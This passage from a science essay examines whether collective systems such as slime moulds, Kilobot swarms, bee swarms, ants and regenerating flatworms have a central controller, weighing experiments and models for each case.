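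Ford and colleagues came close to this removal test, although they did not take away a working centre. To find out whether spirals speed up because their cores shrink, they added small lumps of agarose gel, 25 to 150 micrometres in radius, to stop some cores from shrinking. Spirals that attached to a lump kept turning around it and still sped up. The lump contained no cells, so no special cell in the middle could have been setting the rhythm.

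Cutting up a slug is a more direct test, at a later stage of development. Durston reports that the tip can send waves through the rest of the cells, which makes it a signalling centre. Yet each piece of a cut-up slug reorganizes itself into a slug with a normal pattern, so the slug can replace its centre.

A second test is to put an ordinary member in the suspected leader's place, and a third is to impose a signal from outside. Ford and colleagues did both at once. They engineered cells to produce cyclic AMP in response to light, then flashed light at a small patch of them. The patch contained no special cells, but others gathered around it when the flashes came between 3.5 and 4.5 minutes apart. At shorter intervals the method failed, because at first the cells could relay only every second pulse, and waves from elsewhere took over.

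When the team gradually shortened the interval from 5 to 3.5 minutes over an hour, the artificial centre captured neighbouring territories and produced much larger aggregates. Whoever controls the timing can therefore influence where and how many cells gather. The experiment shows that the cells would follow an outside source within limits, but not that a natural aggregate has one.

### Checking whether neighbours' deviations match

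Researchers can also look for a leader without disturbing the group, by observing whether one member's deviation spreads to the others. Suppose soldiers are marching towards a distant flag and one of them swerves. The others keep going if they are watching the flag, but the swerve spreads if each is watching the soldier beside him. Both groups march in step most of the time, so they can be told apart only when someone deviates.

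De Palo, Yi and Endres (2017), in *A critical-like collective state leads to long-range cell communication in Dictyostelium discoideum*, applied this idea to slime mould. They took each cell's velocity, subtracted the average velocity of the cells around it, and compared what was left with the same quantity for other cells:

$$C(r) = \langle \delta \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \delta \mathbf{u}_j \rangle$$

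Here $\delta\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\delta\mathbf{u}_j$ are the rescaled deviations of two cells a distance $r$ apart, and the brackets average over all such pairs. $C$ is near 1 when the deviations match and near 0 when they are independent. The correlation length, the distance at which $C$ first reaches zero, roughly measures how far one cell's influence extends.

De Palo and colleagues tried the method on simulations of 600 to 1,200 cells that all followed the same rules, then on five existing films of real aggregation, using the tenth of the cells that carried a fluorescent marker. In both cases the correlation length started short and rose as the cells formed streams, until it extended far beyond the nearest neighbours. It was also longer when there were more cells and when the team analysed larger areas. It was shorter in two mutants that aggregate poorly than in normal cells.

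They conclude that aggregation is self-organized and passes close to a critical point between disorder and order, where a change in one cell can affect cells throughout the group. They argue that this would help the cells coordinate over about a millimetre, roughly 100 times the width of a single cell.

The result is reasonably good evidence that the cells are not each following a distant leader or an outside chemical gradient. De Palo and colleagues count both as top-down control, so they test for both together. The result is much weaker evidence against a pacemaker, because cells that relay a pacemaker's signal are also responding to their neighbours, so their deviations would be correlated too. Applying the same analysis to a simulation in which one cell sets the rhythm and the rest relay it would show whether the method can distinguish this from coordination without a pacemaker.

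The evidence for a critical point also has two weaknesses. First, cells converging on one spot move south if they are north of it and west if they are east of it, so neighbours' movements differ from the overall average in similar ways even if the cells ignore one another. De Palo and colleagues used local averages to reduce this problem, but it grows with the size of the neighbourhood averaged over. Deviations from an average must also cancel out, which forces $C$ below zero somewhere within each neighbourhood, and in a larger neighbourhood this can happen at a greater distance. Part of the increase with area may therefore come from the method. Second, the films covered only about a threefold range of cell density, whereas De Palo and colleagues say a proper test would ideally vary it by orders of magnitude.

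### A thousand robots with the same picture

*Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal, 2014) describes an experiment in which 1,024 small robots called Kilobots arranged themselves into shapes such as a starfish and the letter K. Each robot is about three centimetres across, moves on vibrating legs and exchanges infrared messages with others a few body lengths away. No robot directed the others' movements, and no person steered them during the roughly twelve hours they took to form a shape.

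However, every robot stored the same program and a picture of the finished shape. The team also placed four specially programmed seed robots next to the group to fix the shape's position and orientation.

Each robot first worked out how many message relays separated it from a seed. The most distant robots set off first, following the outer edge of the group. As a robot moved, it calculated its coordinates from its distances to stationary robots that already had theirs, beginning with the seeds. Once inside the shape marked in the picture, it kept going until it was about to leave the shape or reached a suitable place behind a robot that had already stopped.

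The program makes the results of the tests for a controller fairly predictable. Removing one ordinary robot would hardly matter. Without the seeds, the robots would have no shared coordinates, and rotating the seeds would rotate the whole shape. Changing the picture in one robot would send that robot to the wrong place, while changing it in all of them would produce a different shape.

Nothing known inside a slime mould cell matches that picture. The cells do share a program. Geberth and Hütt (2009), for instance, model aggregation in *Predicting the Distribution of Spiral Waves from Cell Properties* by having every cell go through the same sequence of changes in its properties. But the program concerns how a cell responds to signals, and altering it affects the aggregate only indirectly. De Palo and colleagues note that mutants with faulty signalling form smaller clusters without streams.

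| Possible controller | Slime mould aggregation | Kilobots |
|---|---|---|
| Leader who gives orders | None found | None |
| Pacemaker or signalling centre | Yes, and ordinary cells can form it | Four seeds fix the position of the shape, but do not set a rhythm |
| Copied plan or program | A program for responding to signals | A program and a picture of the result |
| Broadcast to all parts | No guiding signal, though starvation affects all the cells | Operators can load the program into all the robots at once |
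| Designer, trainer or selection process | Natural selection | Engineers |

A designer finishes work before the group starts, so neither removing members nor measuring correlations can reveal one. Identifying a designer requires evidence about where the group's rules came from. Keller (2009), in *Organisms, Machines, and Thunderstorms*, describes how physicists came to use "self-organization" for both storms and organisms, and to set them apart from machines, which need an outside designer. She objects that this hides a difference between storms and organisms. The mathematics of stable patterns mostly deals with small disturbances to well-defined quantities, whereas organisms can keep functioning through changes to their parts and surroundings that are hard even to quantify. A slime mould has an evolved program for doing this, unlike a thunderstorm.

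While active, neither the Kilobots nor the amoebae have a central controller that both holds the goal and directs the others. This is less surprising for the Kilobots, because each one carries a copy of the goal.

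## How bees and ants decide as a group

Like a Kilobot, a honeybee scout carries part of the goal. She judges nest sites by an inherited standard, which favours a cavity of more than 20 litres, several metres up, with a small south-facing entrance. But she can't rank all the available sites, because she has usually seen only one or a few of them.

### From scouting to take-off

A swarm chooses its nest in roughly these steps:

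1. A few hundred of the swarm's bees, which may number 10,000, search for cavities. The rest wait quietly on the branch and save energy.
2. A scout that finds an acceptable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and duration show where the site is. The better the site, the more circuits she dances.
3. Other scouts follow the dance, fly to the site, judge it for themselves and dance in turn.
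4. Each scout dances less every time she comes back, however good her site is, and eventually stops.
5. Scouts from one site butt the dancers for other sites and give a short buzz, the stop signal. Repeated signals make a dancer more likely to stop.
6. When the scouts at one site reach a quorum, the number that triggers the decision, they return to the swarm and make a piping sound. The other bees warm up their flight muscles, and an hour or more later the swarm leaves.

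The fading in step 4 magnifies differences between sites. If every dance is 15 circuits shorter than the one before, a scout whose first dance has 100 circuits dances seven times and completes 385 circuits in total, while a scout whose first dance has 30 circuits dances twice and completes 45. The better site's first dance is about three times as long, but the site gets more than eight times as much advertising overall. Fading also lets support for a poor site die away even if its supporters never learn that a better one exists.

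So no bee has to compare sites. Each scout dances more for a site the better she judges it to be, and scouts dancing for different sites compete to recruit the same uncommitted scouts. Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested how well this works, using a nearly treeless island off Maine where swarms had to rely on nest boxes (*Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, *American Scientist*, 2006). They offered each swarm four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box. Nearly all the swarms chose the large box, although scouts never found it first.

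A bee swarm prepares to leave for a new home once enough scouts, a quorum, are at one site together. Biologists had long assumed that all the dancers had to agree first, but when Seeley, Visscher and Passino offered swarms two identical, excellent nest boxes, the swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. Preparations began once about 15 bees were at one box together, which implies that some 150 were visiting it in all. The team then put five identical boxes side by side, so that visitors spread out and a quorum took longer to form. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 minutes with a single box. A scout can therefore respond to the number of bees at its own site without knowing how the other sites are doing.

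### Stop signals between rival scouts

Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) filmed 40 dancing scouts for *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*. Other bees gave 23 of the scouts a total of 109 stop signals. In recordings of three more swarms, the signals came disproportionately near the ends of dances, even long ones, which suggests that the signals helped to end the dances.

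Seeley and colleagues tested which scouts send stop signals to which dancers by giving two swarms, one at a time, a choice between identical boxes. They marked visitors to one box with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. Before the decision, dancers received 213 stop signals from bees marked with the other colour and only 24 from bees marked with their own. Once piping began, scouts sent stop signals to dancers for both boxes in proportion to their numbers, which probably helps bring all the scouts back to the swarm before it leaves.

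Two other swarms had only one box. Before the decision, 26 per cent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent in the two-box trials. Bees evidently use the signal mainly against those dancing for a different site, though nobody knows how they recognize these rivals. They might read the location from the dance or smell where the dancer has been. They probably don't rely on the paint, because unmarked dancers in the earlier recordings also received stop signals.

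These experiments show that rival scouts inhibit one another, but they did not include a swarm without stop signals. The claim that the signals prevent deadlock comes from mathematical models.

### The commitment equation

Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, describe the contest with one equation for each site:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \gamma_i x_u + \rho_i x_i x_u - \alpha_i x_i - x_i \sum_{j\neq i} \beta_{ji}\, x_j$$

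Here $x_i$ is the share of scouts committed to site $i$, and $x_u$ is the share that is uncommitted. The four terms are:

- *Discovery*, $\gamma_i x_u$: uncommitted scouts find the site on their own.
- *Recruitment*, $\rho_i x_i x_u$: dancers win over uncommitted scouts. It depends on both shares because a dancer has to meet someone to recruit.
- *Abandonment*, $\alpha_i x_i$: committed scouts lose interest without any outside influence.
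- *Stop signals*, $\beta_{ji} x_i x_j$ for each rival site $j$: supporters of that site make supporters of site $i$ uncommitted again.

A scout discovers a site of quality $v$ at rate $kv$ and abandons it at rate $k/v$. Scouts also recruit others and send stop signals, each at rate $hv$, where $v$ is the quality of the sender's own site. The ratio $h/k$ measures how much the bees influence one another relative to how much they act alone.

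Suppose that site A has quality 5 and site B has quality 4, with $k = 0.1$ and $h = 0.3$. Each site has 20 per cent of the scouts, and 60 per cent are uncommitted. The shares then change at these rates, in arbitrary units of time:

| Term | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | +0.300 | +0.240 |
| Recruitment | +0.180 | +0.144 |
| Abandonment | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Stop signals from the other side | −0.048 | −0.060 |
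| Total | +0.428 | +0.319 |

Site A does better on every line. If the equations are run forward from there, about 98 per cent of the scouts end up committed to A.

The swarm does not always choose the better site. If 60 per cent of the scouts start out committed to B and only 10 per cent to A, the swarm in the same equations chooses B. Reina and colleagues note that when the bees influence one another strongly, the first sites found can build up support, so decisions are fast but less accurate. In the five-box experiment, real swarms mostly avoided this error and chose the best box even though scouts found it late.

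### How stop signals break a tie

If two sites are equally good, the scouts might stay evenly divided, with neither side reaching a quorum. Pais, Hogan and colleagues analyse this case with a closely related model in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (2013). In their model, scouts discover each site and recruit for it at rate $v$, and abandon it at rate $1/v$. The strength of the stop signals, $\sigma$, does not depend on quality, unlike in the equation above.

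Suppose chance gives one side a small lead. Stop signals do not favour that side directly: the number of encounters between rivals is the same for both, so both lose bees at the same rate. But the signals do increase the share of uncommitted scouts, $x_u$. Each committed scout recruits at rate $v x_u$ and gives up at rate $1/v$, so the lead grows if $x_u$ is greater than $1/v^2$. That happens when $\sigma$ exceeds a critical strength:

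$$\sigma^* = \frac{4v^3}{(v^2-1)^2}$$

For two sites of value 3, the critical strength is about 1.7, and for two sites of value 1.5 it is about 8.6. A swarm with $\sigma = 3$ would therefore pick one of the good pair at random but remain undecided over the poor pair. (The formula applies only when $v$ is greater than 1; below that, the tie persists however strong the signals are.)

Indecision over poor sites can be useful because it leaves some scouts free to find a better one. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a tie between two poor sites lasted until the scouts discovered a better third site, which the swarm then chose. If nothing better turns up, the swarm cannot wait indefinitely, since it lives on the honey its members carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that a swarm could gradually strengthen its stop signals until it can choose even between two poor sites,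 but they do not report swarms doing this.

Scouts also have to aim their stop signals at dancers for the rival site. In the 2012 team's model, according to Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind*, a colony ended in deadlock if its scouts gave no stop signals or gave them indiscriminately. If 40 per cent of scouts favoured one site and 20 per cent the other, indiscriminate signals would make the larger side lose bees twice as fast, which would cancel its lead.

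### Do swarms obey laws of perception?

Weber's law holds that the smallest noticeable difference in a quantity is a fixed fraction of that quantity. For example, someone who can only just tell 100 grams from 102 will typically need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. Reina and colleagues looked for this law and two others in simulated swarms, treating the quality of a nest site as the quantity perceived.

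The simulated swarms followed Weber's law, and larger swarms were better at telling sites apart. According to a curve fitted to the simulations, the smallest difference in quality that a swarm could reliably detect fell from about 2.9 units with 10 bees to about 0.26 with 500.

The simulated swarms also decided faster when the sites were better. This fits Piéron's law, which states that reactions speed up as a stimulus gets stronger. The result is less impressive because the model's bees already discover, recruit and send stop signals faster for better sites. Reina and colleagues cite work showing that simple models always follow this law if they accumulate evidence at a rate proportional to the strength of the stimulus.

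The swarms fit the Hick-Hyman law even more loosely. Under this law, reaction time is proportional to the information in a choice, which classic versions calculate from the logarithm of the number of options. But the swarms' decision time grew exponentially with the number of sites, so it fits the law only if information is also defined as growing exponentially with that number.

Reina and colleagues present these results as predictions to test, and none comes from observed swarms. The only earlier test they know of on real colonies, in rock ants, did not find Weber's law. In real swarms, biologists have seen the graded dancing, the stop signals aimed at rivals, the quorum and the preference for the best box.

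### A threshold instead of a comparison

Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) live in colonies of a few hundred at most and move to a new nest together. A scout that accepts a new nest leads others there one at a time. Once enough ants are present at the new nest, scouts switch to carrying their nestmates there, which is much faster.

*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) proposes that each ant scouting for a nest has a fixed standard. If a nest seems to exceed it, she accepts the nest and starts recruiting other ants. Otherwise she keeps searching, and she does not need to remember the nests she has rejected. Some biologists had thought that scouts followed a more complex rule, either visiting several nests and recruiting for the best or hesitating longer before recruiting for a poor one.

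In this model, ants differ in their standards and make errors in judging nests. On average, an ant accepts a good nest on 76 per cent of visits and a poor one on 24 per cent. If every ant accepted nests at exactly these rates and was equally likely to find either nest on each search, 76 per cent of ants would eventually choose the good one. Among 21 such ants choosing independently, the majority would choose the good nest more than 99 per cent of the time.

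The rule also explains why ants can seem to compare nests. Ants that find a poor nest first often move on to a good one, while those that find the good one first tend to stay. Robinson and colleagues reproduced this pattern with simulated ants that could not compare nests. In the simulation, the poor nest was 30 centimetres from the old home and the good one was 120 centimetres away.

They also fitted radio tags to every worker in six colonies and offered each colony one dark nest, which the ants prefer, and two light ones. The team concludes that individual ants probably do not inspect all the options and pick the best, although visiting one nest might still change an ant's standard for the next. The team chose the model's nest qualities and error rates arbitrarily, so the model shows that the rule would be enough, not that ants use it. Lone workers of a related species can, however, compare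 nests that are very close together.

Reina and colleagues note that, under this loose system, rock ant colonies often split between similar nests and have to reunite later.

### Carrying a load together

Longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*), about three millimetres long, carry food far too large for any one of them. They have to keep agreeing on a direction while they move. An ant attached to the load either pulls it or lifts it to reduce friction. Ron, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-stability in cooperative transport by ants in the presence of obstacles*, model how she switches between the two:

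$$r_{\text{lift}\to\text{pull}} = k_c\, e^{F/F_{\text{ind}}}, \qquad r_{\text{pull}\to\text{lift}} = k_c\, e^{-F/F_{\text{ind}}}$$

$F$ is the part of the total force on the load that acts in the direction this ant can pull. $k_c$ is the basic switching rate, and $F_{\text{ind}}$, her "individuality", is roughly how strong the force must be before she responds to it. If $F$ equals $F_{\text{ind}}$, she starts pulling at about seven times the rate at which she stops, so she spends about 88 per cent of her time pulling. Ants at the front therefore mostly pull and those at the back mostly lift, which keeps the load moving in the same direction.

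These followers have lost track of the nest's direction. Ants that have just joined provide this information. Each leads by pulling towards the nest for about ten seconds, then becomes a follower. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* describes a robot that took the leader's role by tugging gently on the load. One ant can steer a group through a series of small turns, but the robot needed the force of two or three ants to reverse the group's direction completely.

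Some ants decide without such leaders. *Leaderless consensus decision-making determines cooperative transport direction in weaver ants* reports that groups of weaver ants carrying a load out of a corridor always left by the side from which more ants were arriving.

In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020) scattered small cubes between crazy ants and their nest to see how the ants would carry a load past obstacles together. Single ants could slip between the cubes, but the load, a ring two centimetres across, often could not. The ants still solved some mazes in which the cubes kept the load out of 55 per cent of the area, close to the 60 per cent at which most mazes have no solution.

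For comparison, the team simulated a ring falling through pegs with random jostling. The ring did as well as the ants in sparse mazes but worse in moderately dense ones, where cubes formed dead ends. The ants' advantage came from ants that weren't carrying anything, which spread out to about ten centimetres around a stuck load. When one of them took hold, she pulled towards the route she had come by, so the group tried several exits in turn. Adding a ten-centimetre sensing range to the simulation brought its performance close to the ants', and a longer range did not improve it further. The ants' efficiency dropped sharply in dead ends deeper than ten centimetres.

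### When following the informed ant fails

Information that is correct for one ant can be wrong for the group. Ron and colleagues placed a barrier across the route of ants carrying a load together, with an opening large enough for a single ant but too small for the load. Newly arrived ants kept pulling the load towards the opening because they had come that way. Sometimes the group stayed stuck there. At other times the load swung far along the barrier and back. With small loads, the group switched unpredictably between the two behaviours.

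In the open, the wide swings would carry the load around a barrier. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* attributes such swings to the forces between the carriers and the informed ants, an explanation that doesn't require any ant to sense the obstacle. So a group can find another way when blocked, as William James's test requires, although none of its members is looking for one. But it may stay stuck for some time before random variation in how the ants pull frees it.

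When some army ants lose the main trail, they may follow one another in a circle until they die of exhaustion. Each ant follows her neighbour as usual, but no ant that knows the way arrives to break the circle.

### Ants and people on the same puzzle

Groups and individuals rarely face the same task, so it is hard to tell how much working as a group helps. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* with a puzzle they could build at any size. The solvers had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits, and the obvious first moves did not lead to a solution.

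The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) gives the group sizes: one ant, about 7 or about 80; and one person, 6 to 9 or 26. Some human groups could talk. Others had to keep silent, avoid gestures and wear masks and sunglasses, so that they communicated mainly by pulling, as ants do. Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, reports these success rates from the paper:

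| Solvers | Result |
|---|---|
| Single ants | Very few ever solved it |
| About 7 ants | About half eventually solved it |
| About 80 ants | All eventually solved it |
| Single people | About 60 per cent solved it in under 13 attempts |
| Groups of people, silent | About 17 per cent did so |
| Groups of people, talking | About 75 per cent did so |

The ant and human figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. On average, people outperformed ants, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human solvers. The effect of group size is clearer, as larger groups greatly improved the ants' performance but worsened that of people working in silence.

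Dreyer and colleagues attribute the ants' improvement to a short-term memory that no single ant has. With 80 ants pulling, one newcomer barely changes the load's course, so after hitting a wall the load tends to slide along it until it reaches an opening. A small group changes direction too easily and keeps returning to the same dead ends. A simulation in which each ant pulls towards the nest for a while and then follows the load behaves much like the real groups, so the Weizmann Institute goes too far in describing the large groups as acting in a "calculated and strategic manner".

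The silent people also went along with the direction in which the load was already moving. According to Dreyer and colleagues, they chose the most obvious manoeuvres because these were the easiest to agree on. Talking removed most of this handicap, but the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that the talking groups did only about as well as their average member. Conforming does an ant almost no harm because she has no plan for the puzzle, whereas a person who conforms may be abandoning the right answer.

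## How cells build and repair a body together

Ants carrying a load get their direction from ants that have just joined. When a flatworm is cut in half, its cells regrow the missing half and stop when the worm is complete, but nobody has found an equivalent guide among them. Michael Levin thinks the cells store the finished shape as an electrical pattern and work towards it, while other biologists explain regrowth by a chain of molecular signals. Experiments on flatworms, birds and frogs provide evidence on this dispute and on whether control lies in a stored pattern, a signalling centre, a few influential cells or the whole tissue.

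### Chemicals, channels and voltage

Cells influence one another partly by releasing chemicals. A morphogen is a signalling chemical whose concentration affects what a cell becomes. If cells in one region make a morphogen and it breaks down as it spreads, its concentration falls with distance from that region, so a cell can respond to its position through the local concentration.

Neighbouring cells can also exchange ions and small molecules directly through gap junctions, protein channels that connect the insides of the two cells.

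The third means is voltage. A cell keeps its inside electrically negative relative to its outside by moving ions across its membrane. It is depolarized when the inside becomes less negative and hyperpolarized when the inside becomes more negative. According to Levin's review *Endogenous bioelectrical networks store non genetic patterning information during development and regeneration*, these voltages affect which genes are active.

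Gap junctions link the voltages of neighbouring cells. *The Endothelium Solves Problems That Endothelial Cells Do Not Know Exist* (McCarron, Lee and Wilson, 2017) collects measurements from the single layer of cells that lines blood vessels. An isolated cell has an electrical resistance of tens of gigaohms, but a cell in an intact rat aorta measures only 26 to 64 megaohms. Since voltage equals current times resistance, a current of one picoampere would shift the voltage of a 20-gigaohm cell by 20 millivolts, but that of a 40-megaohm cell by only 0.04 millivolts. In the intact layer, most of the charge flows into neighbouring cells. A linked cell therefore can't easily hold a voltage of its own, though a whole region can.

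The lining of blood vessels has no coordinating centre, and neighbouring cells differ in what they detect. In the mouse aorta, 82 per cent of the cells responded to the chemical ATP, but large fractions did not respond to three others. McCarron and colleagues propose that the layer pools these partial responses to detect faint signals that no single cell could. They also warn that drugs that block gap junctions have many side effects, which matters for the flatworm experiments.

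### Two heads from one cut

When a planarian worm is cut in two, the cells just behind the cut build a head and those just in front of it build a tail. These cells had almost the same position in the body, so position alone can't determine which they build. Their response must also depend on which way the wound faces or what remains attached. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* notes that biologists have tried almost every conceivable cut, and that most of the pieces grow into complete worms.

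In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, a 2017 paper from Levin's laboratory, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues interfered with this decision in *Dugesia japonica*. They cut off the heads and tails of nearly 600 worms and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. Of the trunks, 25 per cent grew a head at each end, 72 per cent grew into normal-looking worms, and about 3 per cent became shapes without eyes. Side effects of octanol probably don't explain the second heads, because silencing three gap-junction genes also produces them.

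When the team cut 155 of the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, 23 per cent grew two heads, which untreated fragments of this size never do. The team had at first assumed that the drug had missed these worms. Out of 100 treated trunks, about 25 would have two heads after the first cut, and cutting the 72 normal-looking worms again would add about 17 more. Each piece seems to develop independently, because adjacent pieces of one worm could turn out differently.

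The team looked for the hidden difference in the intact worms. An early head gene was active only at the front, a tail gene was active at the back as usual, and the dividing stem cells were in their normal places. In ordinary worms the head end is depolarized relative to the tail, but a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the altered worms had a second depolarized region near the tail.

Durant and colleagues then tried to reverse the change. They cut two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, which hyperpolarizes the tissue by blocking an ion pump. Of 102 worms, 34 per cent grew back with one head, and these continued to regrow a single head through at least four further rounds of cutting. All 102 controls stayed two-headed. When the team gave the drug to altered worms that looked normal, only 1 per cent grew two heads after cutting, instead of 23 per cent.

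Other drugs also change the number of heads. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that depolarization can produce two heads in ordinary worms and that SCH-28080 can produce none. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria*, also from Levin's laboratory, treated fragments from just in front of the tail with drugs that act on chemical messengers:

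| Drug and main effect | Fragments | No head | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U0126, blocks the signalling protein ERK | 102 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| IBMX, raises cyclic AMP | 30 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| MDL12330A, lowers cyclic AMP | 33 | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Bromocriptine, acts on serotonin and dopamine receptors | 81 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Cyclic AMP, the attractant that slime mould cells relay to one another, acts here as a messenger inside cells. Drugs with such different targets all change the number of heads, so getting that result with a drug that alters voltage does not by itself show that the worm stores its body plan in voltage.

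### Does the voltage pattern store a goal?

Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms’ regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) quotes Durant as saying that body-wide electrical gradients "serve as a kind of pattern memory". In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) claim more generally that single cells pursue small goals, such as a chemical balance, while electrically linked cells can store much larger ones, such as the shape of an organ, and restore that shape after injury.

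The best evidence for this reading is that the change lasts for months after the octanol is gone, that it can exist in a worm with normal anatomy, and that a drug that alters cell voltage can undo it. Two-headed worms also behave as if they had a new setpoint. When Durant and colleagues cut 100 of them in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again.

The normal-looking worms fit less well with the idea that their tissue stores a two-headed body as its goal, because three quarters of them fail to grow one each time they regenerate. Durant and colleagues offer a different model, in which a signal running from head to tail continually suppresses random outcomes in a healthy worm, and octanol breaks that signal down. Under this model, the altered worm has lost a memory rather than gained a new one.

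The voltage measurements don't settle this. The dye reaches at most about 50 micrometres into the worm, and the comparison focused on altered worms that later grew two heads. If altered worms that later grew one head had the same depolarized tail, the voltage pattern would determine only the probability of growing two heads, and something else would determine the outcome in each worm. Voltage would be a much better predictor if those worms lacked the depolarized tail.

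SCH-28080 is also an imprecise way to rewrite a pattern, since the worm soaks in it and neither end is targeted. A drug that suppresses heads in general could remove one of two heads without carrying any information about a normal body. General suppression doesn't explain why the worms stay normal afterwards, though, so the drug must be able to switch some lasting state. A more informative experiment would be to depolarize only the tail of an untreated worm, let the voltage recover, and cut the worm weeks later.

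### The molecular account

Biologists who study the genes involved know much more about the first hours after a cut. Miliard, Moreno and colleagues (2025), in *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians*, describe the sequence in another species, *Schmidtea mediterranea*:

1. Muscle cells at any wound switch on the gene *wnt1*, which activates a signalling pathway called Wnt.
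2. Within about six hours, muscle cells at a head-facing wound also strongly switch on *notum*. Its protein inhibits Wnt signalling.
3. Low Wnt activity leads to a head, and high Wnt activity leads to a tail.

Worms need the gene *notum* to regrow a head. If experimenters silence *β-catenin-1*, whose protein carries the Wnt signal inside cells, worms regrow heads in place of tails, and uninjured worms grow heads around their edges.

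A muscle cell may detect which way a wound faces by which of its ends is lost. *Notum* switches on in the fibres that run from head to tail. A head-facing wound removes the front end of such a fibre, while a tail-facing wound removes the rear end. Miliard and colleagues suggest that an inhibitor of *notum* may gather at the front end, so a fibre that lost its front would switch *notum* on and one that lost its rear would not. This local rule would explain how neighbours on either side of a cut can do opposite things without any information about the rest of the body.

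To look for the mechanism, the team silenced *egal-1*, a gene that wounded fibres switch on within three hours. *Notum* then appeared at tail-facing wounds in 13 of 15 worms. Drugs that break down microtubules, the tracks along which cells move their contents, had a similar effect. The worms still grew tails at those wounds, so *notum*, though necessary for a head, is apparently not enough to produce one, at least in the amounts that appeared there. Miliard and colleagues describe the core mechanism as unresolved, and nobody knows what lines up the fibres along the whole body.

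Pietak and colleagues think that nerves provide the direction. In their model, nerve fibres carry morphogens one way along the body, and these chemicals build up differently at the two ends of any fragment. To test this, they cut 94 small pieces without the main nerve cord from the side of the worm, where most nerve fibres run crosswise. All 94 grew a new head at right angles to the old body axis, while all 103 similar pieces that included the nerve cord kept the original direction. This is hard to explain by muscle alone, since the side pieces presumably had lengthwise muscle fibres too.

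The nerve model may also explain how a two-headed worm stays two-headed when it regenerates. Its nerves run from each head towards the middle, so a piece that spans the midpoint contains nerves running in both directions. When Pietak and colleagues cut off both heads, 89 of 90 trunk pieces with the midpoint grew two heads, but only 3 of 41 without it did. If every part of the tissue stored a two-headed body as its setpoint, the pieces without the midpoint should have grown two heads as well. The two-headed form may simply persist through the arrangement of the nerves, with each new head laying down fibres that lead to a head at the next cut.

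That explanation also has gaps. The team traced the nerve directions by hand from stained worms and assumed which way the cargo moved. The molecule that switches on *notum* in the model is hypothetical. The model also does not explain the altered worms that look normal, unless their nerves differ in a way that the stains did not show. Durant and colleagues believe that voltage acts before the head-building genes and argue that existing molecular models cannot explain a change that lasts through repeated cuts. Voltage, nerves and *notum* could all be parts of one causal process. The molecular account currently better explains how a wound becomes a head or a tail, but the hidden change in normal-looking worms is the best reason to think it is incomplete.

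On either account, control in the flatworm is spread out. Almost any piece can regrow a whole worm, so no single region of the intact worm can be the controller. Cells at the wound become influential for a few hours because the cut happened to be there.

### One bird embryo or two

A newly laid bird egg contains a flat disc of tens of thousands of cells, which normally forms one embryo. In the 1940s the French embryologist Hubert Lutz produced twins by cutting the discs of duck eggs. If a scratch keeps two parts of the disc separate for long enough, each can start its own head-to-tail axis, and two embryos may form, sometimes joined together.

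The cells do not have fixed places in one predetermined body. A cell that would have ended up in one embryo's side may instead become part of another's spine. Its genes are the same in both cases, but different cells were in contact while the axis was forming.

A signalling centre explains much of this. In chicks, the axis usually begins at the rear edge of the disc, where cells make a signalling protein called Vg1. The region that starts first inhibits the others, as rival scouts do in a bee swarm. A scratch probably blocks this inhibition, so a second centre can form on the far side. The disc has a centre, but most of the tissue could have supplied it. Twinning is weak evidence for a stored picture of the body, because competition between potential centres would also produce one embryo in an intact disc and two in a divided one.

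### Instructor cells in tadpoles

In the next experiment, a small group of cells does seem to be in charge. In 2011, Blackiston and colleagues in Levin's laboratory depolarized a few scattered cells in frog embryos by opening their chloride channels. Although these "instructor cells" were not pigment cells, the tadpoles' pigment cells multiplied, grew long branches and invaded tissues where they don't belong, much as in the skin cancer melanoma. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, 2023) cites the case as evidence that very few cells can change a whole body.

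Lobikin and colleagues reported in 2015 that the same treatment converted either all of a tadpole's pigment cells or none of them. The cells clearly did not convert independently. If 20 cells each had an even chance of converting, all of them would match in only about one tadpole in 500,000.

Such agreement could arise in two ways. Pigment cells might influence one another until they all do the same thing, as bee scouts do, or one event upstream might affect them all. The pathway that Lobikin and colleagues traced makes the second plausible, because it runs from the instructor cells through serotonin and hormone-producing cells in the pituitary gland to the pigment cells. If the pituitary stage either fires or does not, every pigment cell receives the same signal without needing to interact with its neighbours. In 2017 Lobo, Lobikin and Levin used a computer model to find a combination of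 three treatments that should convert only some of a tadpole's pigment cells, and the combination did so in real tadpoles. The agreement therefore depends on the state of the signalling network and can be broken.

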